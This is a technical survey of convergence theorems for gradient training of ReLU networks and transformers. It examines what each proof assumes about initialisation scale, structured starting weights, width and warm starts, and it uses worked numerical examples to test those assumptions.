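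Boursier and colleagues say that the proof extends easily to nearly orthogonal inputs if their inner products are at most on the order of the starting scale. This bounded-perturbation condition on the data is extremely strict because the starting scale is exponentially small. For comparison, two random unit vectors in 1,000 dimensions typically have an inner product of about 0.03. With larger inner products, neurons can change direction while they grow, and the analysis becomes as hard as the general case.

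### How alignment can trap a network

Alignment removes variety among the neurons that the network may need later. Maennel and colleagues give an example in the limit of infinitesimal initialisation. If every label is positive and the inputs lie in a unit ball, with a constant coordinate added for the bias, the neurons can align with only one direction. The trained network is then equivalent to a single neuron, which generally can't fit the data. They concluded that infinitesimal initialisation is "a bit too strict" as a model of practice, since a larger initialisation leaves some neurons pointing in other directions.

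Boursier and Flammarion proved that the failure also occurs at finite scales. They first proved a general alignment theorem for neurons of starting size λ/√m, with outgoing weights at least as large as the incoming ones. It covers regression and classification if G has no saddle points. The threshold on λ depends on the data but not on the width. At this level of generality, it is unclear how the threshold depends on the number of examples or the input dimension.

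They then applied the theorem to a family of datasets with three points. One member has inputs −0.9, 0 and 0.9 with labels 1, 0.1 and 1, and a second input coordinate fixed at 1 to provide the bias. Two neurons fit it exactly:

f(x) = σ(0.1 − x) + σ(x/0.9).

When the initial weights are small, however, gradient flow converges to the least-squares straight line, which is the constant 0.7. The network's error is then 0.3 at each end and 0.6 in the middle. This happens at every width, including in the infinite-width limit.

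During alignment, every positive neuron that is active on at least one example turns to the same direction and becomes active on all three. Together these neurons act as a single linear function, which grows until it reaches the least-squares fit. To improve on that fit, the network would need a positive neuron that is active at one end but not at the other, and none remains. Adding a neuron with a negative outgoing weight to the least-squares fit never lowers the loss.

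Alignment leaves no neurons in the escape region that Chizat and Bach's argument relies on. Their global convergence theorem still holds for differentiable activations, which preserve the spread of the neurons throughout training. With ReLU and finitely many examples, training can destroy that spread, so starting with a wide spread of directions does not guarantee global convergence.

This failure does not require an extremely small initialisation. Boursier and Flammarion trained a network of 200,000 neurons with λ = 10⁻³ on a similar three-point dataset for two million steps, and it settled on the least-squares line. At this width, each neuron started at a size of about 2 × 10⁻⁶.

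With an unbalanced start, training reaches zero loss on the three-point data. If some incoming vectors are larger than their outgoing weights, some outgoing weights change sign during alignment, which keeps enough variety among the neurons to fit the data. But an unbalanced start does not always work. In another experiment, an eight-neuron network generated 40 data points, and the initial weights of both layers were drawn from independent Gaussians. Training ended with the equivalent of five neurons and missed two small bumps in the target.

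The separation condition in Min and colleagues' theorem rules out this kind of failure. It requires positive cosines between inputs in the same class and negative cosines between inputs in different classes, so one direction per class is enough to classify every example. Boursier and Flammarion conjecture that failures are common in regression when there are at least as many examples as input dimensions. They think classification can fail too, but they have not proved it. They also note that the stuck networks look like the best fits available with so few neurons, so these networks may still predict well on new data. They suggest an intermediate starting scale may be the best compromise in practice, although it is harder to analyse.

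### Weaker conditions for a linear target

Two papers from 2026 avoid the exponential threshold by studying a much simpler problem, in which the inputs are Gaussian and the target is a linear function b·x. A ReLU network can represent this target with two neurons, one pointing along b and one along −b.

Tinaz, Xie and Soltanolkotabi (2026), in *When Both Layers Learn*, train both layers of a two-neuron network by gradient descent. The incoming weights start with standard deviation σ/√d in d dimensions, and σ must be below a constant times √‖b‖. This constant does not depend on d or on the number of examples, which must be at least of order d. The weights therefore need to be smaller than in a standard initialisation only by a fixed factor, whose value the theorem does not give. After an initial period of order log(√‖b‖/σ), the network converges exponentially to the exact target.

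Starting with small weights helps here because the loss has flat regions that training can reach from larger weights. Suppose both neurons point along b, with strengths 2 and −1. The network then outputs the correct value wherever b·x is positive and zero everywhere else. Neither neuron is active on the inputs the network gets wrong, so the gradient vanishes. Tinaz and colleagues show one run that starts with large weights and stalls in such a region, and another that starts with small weights and reaches the target. They also assume that the outgoing weights start with opposite signs. When they chose the signs at random, training got stuck only in runs where the two signs matched, and random signs match half the time.

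*SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* (Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues, 2026) extended the analysis to any width and to stochastic gradient descent with one example per step. With four or more neurons, infinitely many arrangements fit the target exactly, and in most of them the neurons do not point along b or −b. The theorem proves condensation at a finite starting scale, because training from a small start still brings every neuron close to one of these two directions. The layers need not be balanced, but their sizes must lie within 25 per cent of a common minimum.

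For a relative error r, the product of the sizes of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights must start at about r⁴ times its final value. A neuron has to grow by a factor of about 1/r to point within an angle r of its target direction, and this growth multiplies the product by about 1/r². At the end of alignment, the product is therefore only about r² times its final value, and the network's output is negligible. For an error of 1 per cent, each layer's weights must start at about 10⁻⁴ times their final size, before constants.

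The threshold no longer depends exponentially on the number of examples because the same pull acts on every neuron. Tsikouras and colleagues show that, for Gaussian inputs, the average of (b·x)x over the inputs that activate a neuron's ReLU, counting the others as zero, is b/2 whichever way the neuron points. No neuron can then become large while another is still turning slowly, which is what causes the exponential dependence in Min and colleagues' proof. The bound on the number of training steps is still large. With 100 input dimensions, 100 neurons, an error of 1 per cent and a 10 per cent chance of failure, it is about six trillion, ignoring constants.

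Ordinary least squares would solve this problem directly, and neither proof covers a nonlinear target. Extending early-alignment results to ReLU networks with more than two layers appears to be "widely open", according to *Compressive Sensing* (2026), an overview of links between signal recovery and deep learning.

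## What do transformer proofs assume when they start near zero?

A transformer multiplies more weight matrices together than a two-layer network does, so when its weights start near zero, it begins near a more complicated saddle point. Some convergence proofs set many of the starting weights to exactly zero and arrange the rest in a special pattern, so that the resulting system is simple enough to solve. Others start every weight at a small random value and track only the largest terms in the loss.

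### Attention with and without the softmax

An attention layer acts on a sequence of vectors, called tokens, one for each position. It multiplies each token by three trained matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. The scores described earlier are the inner products of a position's query with every key, and the weighted average is over the values. If the tokens are the columns of a matrix E, the formula is

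f(E) = E + W_P W_V E · softmax((W_K E)ᵀ W_Q E / ρ),

where W_P is an output matrix, ρ is a constant, and the softmax acts on each column separately.

Linear self-attention drops the softmax. It also replaces the product W_P W_V by a single trained matrix V, and W_KᵀW_Q by a single trained matrix A:

f(E) = E + V E · (EᵀAE)/ρ.

The output now contains one factor of V and one of A, much like the product uv in the two-weight network.

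*Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (Zhang, Frei and Bartlett, 2023) proves that such a layer can learn to do linear regression from the examples in its prompt. Each prompt contains N inputs xᵢ in d dimensions with labels yᵢ = w·xᵢ, followed by a query input x without a label. The vector w is drawn from a standard Gaussian anew for each prompt, so the layer must infer it from the examples. This is a simple case of in-context learning, in which a model adapts to a new task without changing its weights.

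The columns of E are the pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) followed by (x, 0), and the layer's prediction is the bottom-right entry of its output. The inputs are Gaussian with mean zero and covariance matrix Λ, and ρ = N. The loss is the squared error averaged over all possible prompts.

### The two starting matrices

V and A are (d + 1) × (d + 1) matrices. Zhang and colleagues start V at zero except for its bottom-right entry, which is σ. They start A with σS in its top-left d × d block and zeros in its last row and column. The matrix S is symmetric, has no negative eigenvalues, and has a Frobenius norm of 1. One can choose S at random by drawing a Gaussian matrix M and dividing MMᵀ by its Frobenius norm.

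Most of the zeros are harmless, because those entries never affect the prediction. But 2d of them would affect it if they were not zero. The proof shows that they stay at zero throughout training, because w and −w are equally likely and their contributions to the gradient cancel. If u is the remaining entry of V and U the remaining block of A, the prediction becomes

ŷ = u · gᵀUx, where g = (1/N) Σ yᵢxᵢ.

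This is a two-layer linear network in which one layer is a single number. For a long prompt, g is close to Λw, so the prediction is close to w·x if uU equals Λ⁻¹.

The theorem uses the matrix

Γ = (1 + 1/N)Λ + (tr Λ/N)I,

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. If

σ²‖Γ‖√d < 2,

with ‖Γ‖ the largest eigenvalue, gradient flow converges to a global minimum at which uU = Γ⁻¹.

The global minimum is not a perfect predictor. With uncorrelated inputs of variance 1 (Λ = I), d = 20 and N = 40, Γ is 1.525 times the identity. On a very long test prompt, the trained layer therefore predicts about 66 per cent of the correct value. Training shrinks its predictions because an average over 40 examples is noisy.

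Zhang and colleagues also proved convergence when the covariance varies from prompt to prompt, under a different limit on the initialisation scale σ. But the trained layer predicts badly in this setting. For example, if the variances follow a standard exponential distribution and the prompts are very long, its average prediction is a third of the correct value. A convergence theorem can therefore hold even when the network is too simple for its task.

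### How small is small enough?

The table gives the limit on σ for Λ = I and two problem sizes. The smaller size matches a setting in which Zhang and colleagues trained full transformers.

| | d = 20, N = 40 | d = N = 1,024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Upper limit on σ | 0.54 | 0.18 |
| Value of u after training | 1.71 | 4.0 |
| Typical entry of U at the limit | 0.027 | 0.00017 |
| Typical entry under the simple Xavier rule | 0.22 | 0.031 |

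This condition is mild compared with the exponentially small thresholds for ReLU networks and matrix sensing. If N grows in proportion to d, the limit falls only as d^(−1/4). In the smaller problem, u can start at almost a third of its final value, and σ need not tend to zero.

However, σ is the size of the whole block U, measured as the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A block with Xavier entries has size about √d, which is 4.5 for d = 20 and 32 for d = 1,024. At the limit, U is therefore about 8 times smaller than a standard Xavier start for d = 20 and about 180 times smaller for d = 1,024.

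The condition ensures that the starting loss is lower than the loss of a network that always outputs zero. Gradient flow never raises the loss, so u can't pass through zero, where the output would be zero. For d = 1 and long prompts, the condition reduces to σ² < 2, which is the same as requiring uv to start between 0 and 2 in the two-weight network.

The factor √d comes from a general inequality that can be very loose. For Λ = I, direct calculation shows that the starting loss is low enough whenever σ²(1 + (d + 1)/N) is below 2 tr S. Since tr S is at least 1, any σ up to about 1.1 works in the smaller problem and any σ up to about 1.0 in the larger one.

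The guaranteed speed is also well below the actual speed. For d = 20, N = 40 and σ = 0.1, with S proportional to the identity, the theorem's PL constant is about 0.00007. At that rate, uU would get halfway to its target in about 19,000 time units. Solving the equations exactly for this start shows that it gets halfway in 0.63 time units.

### Why the proof needs the structure

The gradient with respect to U is proportional to u, so the PL constant is proportional to u², and the proof must show that u stays away from zero. The loss stays below its starting value, which puts a lower bound on the product of u and the size of U. Zhang and colleagues use balancedness to turn this into a bound on u alone. Gradient flow preserves the difference between u² and the squared size of U. These two quantities both start at σ², so they stay equal, and the lower bound on the product is also a lower bound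 on u².

Exact balance simplifies the argument here but isn't necessary. If the squared sizes of u and U differed by a fixed amount, u still couldn't approach zero while their product stayed above a positive bound. Balance also determines how the final answer Γ⁻¹ is split between u and U, but the prediction depends only on their product.

The form of S is a stronger assumption. Taking S proportional to MMᵀ amounts to starting with identical query and key matrices. For Λ = I and large d, a random MMᵀ makes an angle of about 45 degrees with the identity matrix, which is the direction U must reach, so this start already contains much of the solution. If the query and key matrices were independent, as they normally are at the start, their product would be almost at right angles to the identity, with a typical cosine of 1/d and a random sign. An independent start would probably still escape from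 the saddle if σ were small, because u would be much larger than the part of U that it interacts with. But the starting loss could be higher than the loss at zero output, in which case the proof would not apply.

The proof also assumes that 2d relevant entries start at exactly zero. If they start slightly away from zero, the d entries in V and the d entries in A can make each other grow. For Λ = I, they grow at a rate of about 1 while all weights are small, whereas u and U grow together at rate √d. In the example with σ = 0.1, these entries would not have doubled by the time uU was halfway to its target. This rough calculation suggests that training does not need exact zeros, but Zhang and colleagues leave other random starts to future work. The imposed pattern is therefore further from practice than the limit on σ.

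### Starting every weight at random

Chen and Luo (2025), in *From Condensation to Rank Collapse*, draw every weight independently from a Gaussian with standard deviation ε. They keep the softmax and train separate query and key matrices. Their network has one attention layer followed by a two-layer feed-forward network with tanh activations. It sorts sequences of s tokens into two classes, labelled yᵢ = ±1. The loss is the average of e^(−yᵢf) over n training sequences, where f is the network's output at the last position.

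The largest term in the loss comes from following the powers of ε through the network:

1. Each attention score contains one query weight and one key weight, so it has order ε². The softmax of nearly equal scores gives every position a weight of 1/s, up to a correction of order ε².
2. The attention layer therefore outputs almost exactly mᵢV, where mᵢ is the average token of sequence i and V is now the value matrix alone. This has order ε.
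3. The feed-forward layer multiplies by its incoming weights W and its outgoing weights a. For small inputs tanh z is close to z, so the final output is about mᵢVWa, which has order ε³.
4. For small f, e^(−yf) is close to 1 − yf.

The loss is therefore

L ≈ 1 − (1/n) Σ yᵢ mᵢVWa,

with a leading term of order ε³ that contains no query or key weights. They first appear through the correction to the attention weights, which changes the output by order ε⁵.

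Differentiating removes one factor of ε, so the gradient has order ε² for V, W and a but only ε⁴ for the query and key weights. Since all the weights start at size ε, the first group changes about 1/ε² times faster, or 10,000 times when ε = 0.01. Early in training, the attention weights stay almost equal and the layer averages its tokens.

### What the proof establishes about escape

If we keep only the leading term, V matters only through its component along one direction, the label-weighted sum of all the tokens. Write E for the product of this component with W and a. Gradient flow then raises E, and in suitable time units

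dE/dt ≥ 3E^(4/3).

If E starts positive, it reaches infinity no later than time E(0)^(−1/3). Since E(0) has order ε³, this time has order 1/ε, as it did for the product of three weights discussed earlier.

Changing the sign of a changes the sign of E, so half of all random starts have a negative E. Chen and Luo prove that E still becomes positive with probability 1. As in the two-weight network, the exceptions form a set of measure zero. For starts with a negative E, they give no explicit bound on how long the network takes to escape.

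The weights become infinite in finite time only in the simplified equations, not in the full network. Before that happens, they leave the region where the simplified equations are accurate. The theorem therefore describes the simplified equations, and Chen and Luo do not give a value of ε below which the full network follows them closely enough.

### What Chen and Luo assume about condensation and attention

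Chen and Luo write in their introduction that small initialisation guarantees condensation, but their theorem on condensation assumes that training has already reached a favourable arrangement. Every hidden unit must help raise E, and the weight vectors of any two units must be less than 90 degrees apart after accounting for the signs of their other weights. They prove that this arrangement persists and that the columns of V then line up with the label-weighted sum of the tokens, but they do not prove that training reaches it. In a random start, each pair of units has about an even chance of satisfying the angle condition, and a layer of 640 units has about 200,000 pairs, so training has to produce the arrangement.

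The analysis of the query and key matrices starts from another assumption. It requires that V, W and a have almost stopped changing while the query and key weights are still of some small order δ. The tanh is also left out. The equations then become linear:

dW_Q/dt = F W_K and dW_K/dt = Fᵀ W_Q,

where F is a fixed matrix that depends on the data and the other weights. The part of the query and key matrices along each singular direction of F grows exponentially at a rate equal to its singular value. If one singular value is larger than the rest, its direction dominates and both matrices approach rank one after division by their size. Chen and Luo call this rank collapse.

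This works like power iteration in matrix sensing and has the same limitation. The matrices approach rank one as time goes to infinity, but the equations hold only while the query and key weights are small. Suppose F has singular values 1 and ½ and both directions start at size 0.01. When the leading direction reaches size 1, at about t = 4.6, the other has reached 0.1, so the matrices are still far from rank one. A smaller δ would allow more time for them to get closer.

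The assumption also restricts the task. Each example contributes to F in proportion to its loss under equal attention weights. If averaging the tokens classifies every example with a tiny loss, F is also tiny, and the query and key weights hardly move. The second stage therefore needs data on which averaging leaves substantial errors.

### Checks on synthetic data and WikiText

Chen and Luo tested the assumptions on an artificial language task. Each sequence has ten tokens, one of which is an "anchor", and the correct answer depends on the anchor and the token after it. They trained a one-layer transformer of width 640 with AdamW, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight. The weights started with a standard deviation of 640^(−0.85), or about 0.004, roughly a tenth of what the simple Xavier rule would give.

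The loss fell quickly while V, W and a condensed, then plateaued while the query and key matrices changed and lost rank. The share of units and pairs satisfying the condensation condition approached 100 per cent within 200 steps. This is good evidence for the condition on this task, but the theorem requires it to hold for every unit and every pair.

The evidence that the other weights stop changing is weaker. Their singular directions hardly changed between neighbouring time steps, but many small changes in the same direction could still add up. The flat loss and the small query and key weights at the start of the second stage do fit the assumption.

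Chen and Luo also trained a two-layer transformer of width 64 on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, to predict the last token of each sequence. The starting standard deviation was 64^(−1.2), or about 0.007, which is about 1/18 of the simple Xavier value for a layer with 64 inputs. Similarity plots of the weights showed the same order of events, but they did not report separate checks of the two assumptions for this experiment.

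The ε³ calculation also does not apply to the WikiText model, which has residual connections. The feed-forward layer therefore receives the tokens directly as well as through V, so its contribution begins at order ε² instead of ε³. Chen and Luo left out layer normalisation, a standard component that rescales the signal and would change the order again. The experiment suggests that the two stages can occur beyond the cases the theory covers, but it does not test the theory's explanation of them.

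### Other starts for in-context learning

Some proofs about more elaborate attention layers also assume small initialisation. According to Chen and Luo, a 2024 paper by Siyu Chen and colleagues rigorously proves that gradient flow for multi-head softmax attention converges on in-context linear regression from a sufficiently small initialisation. Chen and Luo also cite 2025 work by Yedi Zhang and colleagues, who used small initialisation to analyse how linear attention learns in context.

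Jin, Balasubramanian and Lai (2024), in *In-context Learning for Mixture of Linear Regressions*, adapt the structured start to noisy labels and to a task vector β that takes one of K fixed values. They keep the same zeros but replace S by C^(1/2)ΘΘᵀC^(1/2), where C is the average of ββᵀ and Θ is a suitably scaled matrix. The start therefore uses information about the tasks the network is supposed to learn, and Jin and colleagues describe it as encoding prior knowledge.

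Their limit on the starting scale γ is

γ² ≤ 2λ_min / (√d((1 + (d + 1)/n)λ_max + ϑ²/n)),

where λ_min and λ_max are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of C, n is the prompt length and ϑ² is the noise variance. If C is the identity and there is no noise, this is essentially the condition of Zhang and colleagues. But the theorem also assumes that β averages to zero, in which case K vectors span at most K − 1 directions. With K ≤ d, λ_min is therefore zero and no positive γ satisfies the condition. Their experiments used 2 to 20 components in 32 dimensions, so the theorem covers none of them.

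In those experiments, Jin and colleagues trained deeper transformers with Adam, another adaptive variant of gradient descent, starting from standard Gaussian weights. The models still predicted well when the prompts were long enough. This is evidence that practical training does not need the structured start, although both the models and the training method differ from those in the theorem.

Zhang and Cao (2026), in *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent*, start a softmax attention layer with every weight at exactly zero. In linear self-attention, the weights would never move from this start, because the output is a product of two zero matrices. With softmax, equal scores still give every position a positive weight, so the layer averages its tokens even when A is zero. The gradient with respect to V is then nonzero, so V changes from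 the first training step.

Each prompt contains n labelled examples and a current guess θ₀ for a linear classifier. The layer learns to imitate one gradient descent step on the examples' exponential loss. The inputs, the true classifiers and the guesses have no preferred direction, so the gradient has none either. V and A therefore each keep a single non-zero block, a multiple of the identity, and training involves only two numbers, C₁ and C₂.

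Zhang and Cao prove a PL inequality for these two numbers and exponential convergence to the only minimum in a bounded region. If the inputs and the imitated step both have scale 1, that minimum is close to C₁ = 1.65 and C₂ = 1. The theorem requires n to be at least of order d² and the step size to be at most of order 1/n. Ignoring constants, it therefore allows on the order of a million steps for each constant-factor reduction in the excess loss when d = 100.

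| Work | Attention | Start | Condition on size | What the proof shows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhang and colleagues | linear | zero blocks, balanced, S without negative eigenvalues | σ²‖Γ‖√d < 2 | convergence to a global minimum |
| Jin and colleagues | linear | same zeros, block built from the task covariance | γ limited by λ_min/λ_max | convergence to a global minimum |
| Chen and Luo | softmax | every weight Gaussian | ε small, no stated threshold | escape in the simplified equations; the rest under further assumptions |
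| Zhang and Cao | softmax | every weight zero | none | exponential convergence to the only minimum in a bounded region |

The zero start works only because Zhang and Cao train A as one matrix. If A were the product of separate query and key matrices that both started at zero, each matrix's gradient would contain the other as a factor, so both would stay at zero. The layer would learn V but keep giving every example the same weight. A small random start avoids this but breaks the symmetry that reduced the problem to two numbers.

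## What do transformer proofs assume about width, warm starts and noise?

Other transformer proofs do not initialise the weights near zero. Some reuse the kernel argument for wide feed-forward networks. One line of work instead explicitly bounds the initial loss, and another assumes that the data or the initial weights are close to an ideal pattern.

### Why softmax complicates the kernel argument

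A single attention head lacks the averaging over neurons that keeps the kernel of a wide feed-forward network close to a fixed matrix. The head's score for two tokens x and x′ is τ x·(W_QᵀW_K)x′, where τ is a scaling factor and W_Q and W_K are the query and key matrices, each with m rows. If the entries of W_Q and W_K start as standard Gaussians, each entry of W_QᵀW_K is a sum of m random products, so its size is about √m.

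The original transformer scales attention scores by τ = 1/√m, where m is the head width. This keeps the scores at order 1, but they and the kernel stay random however wide the head is. With τ = 1/m, the scores shrink to zero as m grows and the kernel has a fixed limit, but in that limit every token gets equal weight, so the layer only averages. At width 10,000, this scaling makes the scores 100 times smaller than the original one does.

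Wu, Chrysos and colleagues (2023) proved convergence under both scalings at finite width in *On the Convergence of Encoder-only Shallow Transformers*. Their network has one softmax head, a ReLU, an average over positions and a linear output. They avoid the limiting kernel by using only the gradient of the loss with respect to the output weights. Let F be the matrix whose rows are the last hidden layer's outputs on the n training sequences, and let f and y be the vectors of predictions and targets. For squared error, this gradient is Fᵀ(f − y), so its length is at least α‖f − y‖, where α is the smallest singular value of F. This gives a PL inequality as long as α stays bounded away from zero, which requires a width of at least n.

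The proof must then show that F changes little while the attention weights move. The ReLU proofs could count the neurons that switch on or off, but in softmax every attention weight depends on every score. Wu and colleagues bound the change in one position's attention weights by

2τC²T(λ_Q‖ΔW_K‖ + λ_K‖ΔW_Q‖),

where T is the number of tokens, λ_Q and λ_K bound the sizes of the two matrices, and C√T bounds the size of the whole sequence. The factor T allows for a single token that carries all of the sequence's length. If every token has length at most C, the same calculation gives a bound without T.

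The final conditions require α² and α³ to exceed certain multiples of the square root of the starting loss. Wu and colleagues show that the He rule and the LeCun rule (the same variance as the simple Xavier rule) satisfy them when the width is of order n³, ignoring logarithms, where n is the number of sequences. Their headline figure of n² applies to the scaling τ = 1/m, under which attention turns into averaging. For 1,000 sequences, n³ is a billion and n² is a million.

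They also assume that the tokens within a sequence are linearly independent and that different sequences are rarely similar. The stated probability of failure includes a term exp(−Ω(1/(T(n − 1)^c))) for some c > 0. For long sequences this term is close to 1 unless the hidden constant is large, which weakens the guarantee.

In practice, training on n = 100 random examples converged at widths of 100 and above, far below n³, which is a million. In a vision transformer trained on handwritten digits, the 1/m scaling made training slower at width 1,024 and extremely slow at 16,384, which fits the explanation that attention degenerates into averaging.

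### Many heads and an enforced ball

Arda, Cayci and Eryilmaz (2026), in *Finite-Time Analysis of Gradient Descent for Shallow Transformers*, recover a fixed kernel by averaging over heads. Their network has m independent heads, each feeding one neuron:

f(X) = (1/√m) Σ cᵢσ(Uᵢ·aᵢ), with aᵢ = X softmax(XᵀWᵢq).

The columns of X are the tokens, q is a query vector that training does not change, and σ is a smooth, bounded activation. Each matrix Wᵢ stands for the product of a key and a query matrix. As m grows, the kernel approaches a fixed limit to which the attention weights still contribute. The mean-field theorem for attention also takes the number of heads to infinity, but in that setting the heads' parameters can move far from their initial values.

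The entries of Wᵢ and Uᵢ start as standard Gaussians and each cᵢ starts at +1 or −1, with the heads paired so that the output is zero. Each Wᵢ, Uᵢ and cᵢ must stay within a distance ρ/√m of its starting value, with a separate ρ for each type of weight. After every training step, the algorithm projects any weight that has moved beyond that distance back to the nearest allowed point. Du and colleagues proved that their weights stay close to their starting values, whereas here the algorithm forces them to. Arda and colleagues present this projection as an analytical device and suggest that weight decay or early stopping can have a similar effect in practice.

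Let d be the token dimension and D = d + log(m/δ). With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the average of the weights over t steps has a training loss of order at most

D²/√t + √(D log(n/δ)/m) + √(D³/m).

The first term is the error left by stopping after t steps. The second measures how well m random heads can represent the target on all n examples at once, and the third comes from treating the network as linear.

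The number of examples appears only inside a logarithm, and the kernel's smallest eigenvalue does not appear. This is possible because the theorem restricts the labels, much as the margin assumption does in classification. The labels must come from a function that infinitely many heads could represent by each moving a bounded amount, and ρ must be large enough to allow that movement. For other targets, the bound gains a term equal to the smallest possible approximation error.

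The network can still need to be very large when the dependence on n is logarithmic. With d = 64 and δ = 0.1, bringing each term down to 0.01 takes about 7 billion heads and 600 billion steps, ignoring constants. The bound also stays above zero at any fixed width, whereas the theorem of Wu and colleagues gives exponential convergence to zero loss without assuming that the labels follow a particular kind of function.

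The bound does not depend on the sequence length. The softmax's derivative enters the gradient for Wᵢ only through the weighted covariance matrix of the tokens. If every token has norm at most 1, this matrix also has norm at most 1, however many tokens there are.

To test the bound, Arda and colleagues trained networks with 8 to 256 heads on 5,000 sequences whose labels satisfied the assumption. The lowest training loss fell roughly as 1/√m. The predicted scaling therefore appears at small widths too, at least when the labels satisfy the assumption.

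### A limit on the starting loss

Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Convergence of Gradient Descent on Learning Transformers with Residual Connections*, study one complete transformer layer without layer normalisation. It has query, key and value matrices W_Q, W_K and W_V, feed-forward matrices W₁ and W₂, and an output matrix W_U. Let Z be the attention output plus the layer's input, and H the matrix of feed-forward activations for every token in the training set. Writing s(·) for the smallest singular value of a matrix, they prove that each step of size μ multiplies the loss by at most 1 − μα, where

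α = s(W_U)²s(H)²/16

at the start. The theorem holds if the starting loss Φ, which is half the sum of the squared errors, is small enough. For P sequences of M tokens, let

g = α(1 − √(1 − μα)) and B = 1 + ‖W₁‖‖W₂‖,

and let z, x and l be the largest values of ‖Z‖, of the size of an input sequence and of the length of a token. Then √Φ must be no larger than any of these three quantities:

- 2√2 g/(27√P z) times the smaller of s(W₁)/(‖W₂‖‖W_U‖) and s(W₂)/(‖W₁‖‖W_U‖)
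- 2√2 g/(27√P B) times the smaller of s(W_U)/z and s(W_V)/(√M x‖W_U‖)
- 4√2 g/(243√(MP) l x² B‖W_U‖‖W_V‖) times the smaller of s(W_Q)/‖W_K‖ and s(W_K)/‖W_Q‖

Further limits mainly keep Z and H from moving too far. Each of the three limits above comes from bounding how far a matrix moves and requiring that distance to be at most half of the matrix's smallest singular value. All three are therefore bounded-movement conditions rewritten as conditions on the starting loss.

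For small steps, g is about μα²/2, so the loss permitted by the inequality goes to zero with the step size, although smaller steps should make convergence easier to prove. This happens because the proof uses a loose estimate of the distance travelled. That distance contains the factor μ/(1 − √(1 − μα)), which never exceeds 2/α, but the proof replaces the μ in the numerator with its upper limit 1/α. Keeping μ would allow α/2 in place of g in all three lines.

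An ordinary random start does not meet the requirement at any realistic width. One example uses the simple Xavier rule, one output per token, and 1,000 sequences of ten orthogonal unit-length tokens with labels ±1. As the feed-forward layer widens, the second limit shrinks because the largest permitted step size falls faster than α rises. With the correction, the limit grows as the square root of the width, but by a rough calculation the network still needs more than 10¹³ feed-forward neurons to meet it.

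For α to control the whole error, the feed-forward layer also needs at least as many neurons as the training set has tokens, and the output dimension can't exceed the embedding dimension d. With more than d outputs, every prediction lies in a d-dimensional subspace, so the loss can't reach zero unless the labels lie in that subspace too. Language models usually have many more outputs than embedding dimensions. Qin and colleagues describe their result as local and leave initialisation strategies out of its scope, so it is best read as applying to training that starts near a solution.

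The theorem helps explain why residual connections are useful. If all the attention scores are nearly equal, attention gives every position nearly the same vector. Without the residual connection, the rows of Z are then nearly identical and its smallest singular value is close to zero. Adding the input back restores the differences between positions. On a set of climate measurements, adding the connection raised the ratio s(Z)²/‖Z‖, which governs the predicted rate, from about 10⁻¹³ to 0.56, and training was faster.

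### Tokens near a few patterns

*A Theoretical Understanding of Shallow Vision Transformers* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) takes as its ideal case an image made of a few repeated patterns. Each token has length 1 and lies within a distance τ of one of M patterns. The label depends on which of two particular patterns occurs more often in the image.

The noise τ must be less than a quarter of the smallest distance between patterns, which ensures that two tokens with the same pattern are closer together than two with different patterns. Orthogonal patterns of length 1 are √2 apart, so the noise can have length up to 0.35. In 768 dimensions, that is independent noise of about 0.013 per coordinate.

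The proof also assumes a warm start. The initial value matrix must map the patterns to within distance v of orthonormal vectors, with v at most of order 1/M. The query and key matrices must do the same to within distance k < ½. For each of the two patterns that determine the label, the query and key must be close to the same vector.

A wide random value matrix nearly meets its part of this assumption, because it sends orthogonal patterns to nearly orthogonal vectors. The required match between queries and keys is much harder to satisfy. Two vectors within ½ of the same unit vector are less than 60 degrees apart, but independent random query and key matrices send a pattern to vectors about 90 degrees apart, and extra width brings the angle closer to 90. Li and colleagues write that they impose the match to avoid very small initial attention and that it can be relaxed.

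The errors enter the conclusion in two places. Let p be the average fraction of tokens with the winning pattern and p′ the fraction with the losing one. The theorem requires

p ≥ p′e^(k+τ)/(1 − v − τ).

With v = 0.1, k = 0.2 and τ = 0.03, the winning pattern must be about 1.45 times as common as the losing one. The number of training examples must also be at least of order

1/(p − c(v + τ))²

for an unspecified constant c, leaving out a negligible term. For p = 0.3 and c = 1, this is 11 when there is no error, 25 when v + τ = 0.1, 100 when it is 0.2 and 10,000 when it is 0.29. At 0.3 the guarantee disappears. So the theorem tolerates errors only up to about the fraction of useful tokens, though training itself may succeed beyond that point.

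In synthetic experiments, the number of examples needed grew with v as the formula predicts. But those runs started with query and key matrices proportional to the identity, so the two already matched. For real images, Li and colleagues started from pretrained models, and the better one reached higher accuracy. The theorem predicts this direction, but accuracy does not measure how closely the starting matrices fit the assumed pattern.

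*How Do Nonlinear Transformers Learn and Generalize in In-Context Learning?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar setup for prompts that contain labelled examples. Each input is μ + κν, where μ is a pattern that can determine the label, ν is an irrelevant pattern of the same length, and κ is random with size at most ½. All the patterns are orthogonal. If they have length 1, the inner product of two inputs is at least 0.75 when they share a relevant pattern and at most 0.25 when they don't. These ranges would meet if the limit on |κ| were raised to about 0.71, so the limit of ½ leaves a margin.

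Here the query and key matrices both start with the same number δ ≤ 0.2 in the diagonal entries that act on the inputs and zeros elsewhere, so the starting score of two inputs is δ² times their inner product. With δ = 0.2, examples that share the query's pattern score between 0.03 and 0.05, and the others score between −0.01 and 0.01. This difference changes the attention weights by only a few per cent, but it favours the right examples for every pattern, so training only has to amplify it. It exists only because the query and key matrices match, as they do in the structured start for linear self-attention.

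### Softmax attention with Gaussian inputs

Goel, Soltanolkotabi and Bartlett (2026), in *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention*, use the limit of infinitely many tokens as their ideal case. Weighting a Gaussian distribution over z by e^(a·z) shifts its mean by Σa, where Σ is its covariance. If the tokens are Gaussian with mean zero, the softmax average for a query x therefore approaches ΣVᵀx, where V combines the key and query matrices. This is linear in x, so training becomes matrix factorisation. The rest of the proof shows that the gradients with n tokens are close enough to those in the limit.

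The theorem covers any number of softmax layers trained together. The excess test loss falls exponentially to a floor of order 1/n, ignoring logarithmic factors, and neither the rate nor the floor depends on depth. The algorithm, Hera-PSD, is a preconditioned form of gradient descent. It rescales each layer's weights using the covariance of that layer's input tokens, and it adds a penalty that keeps the factors balanced.

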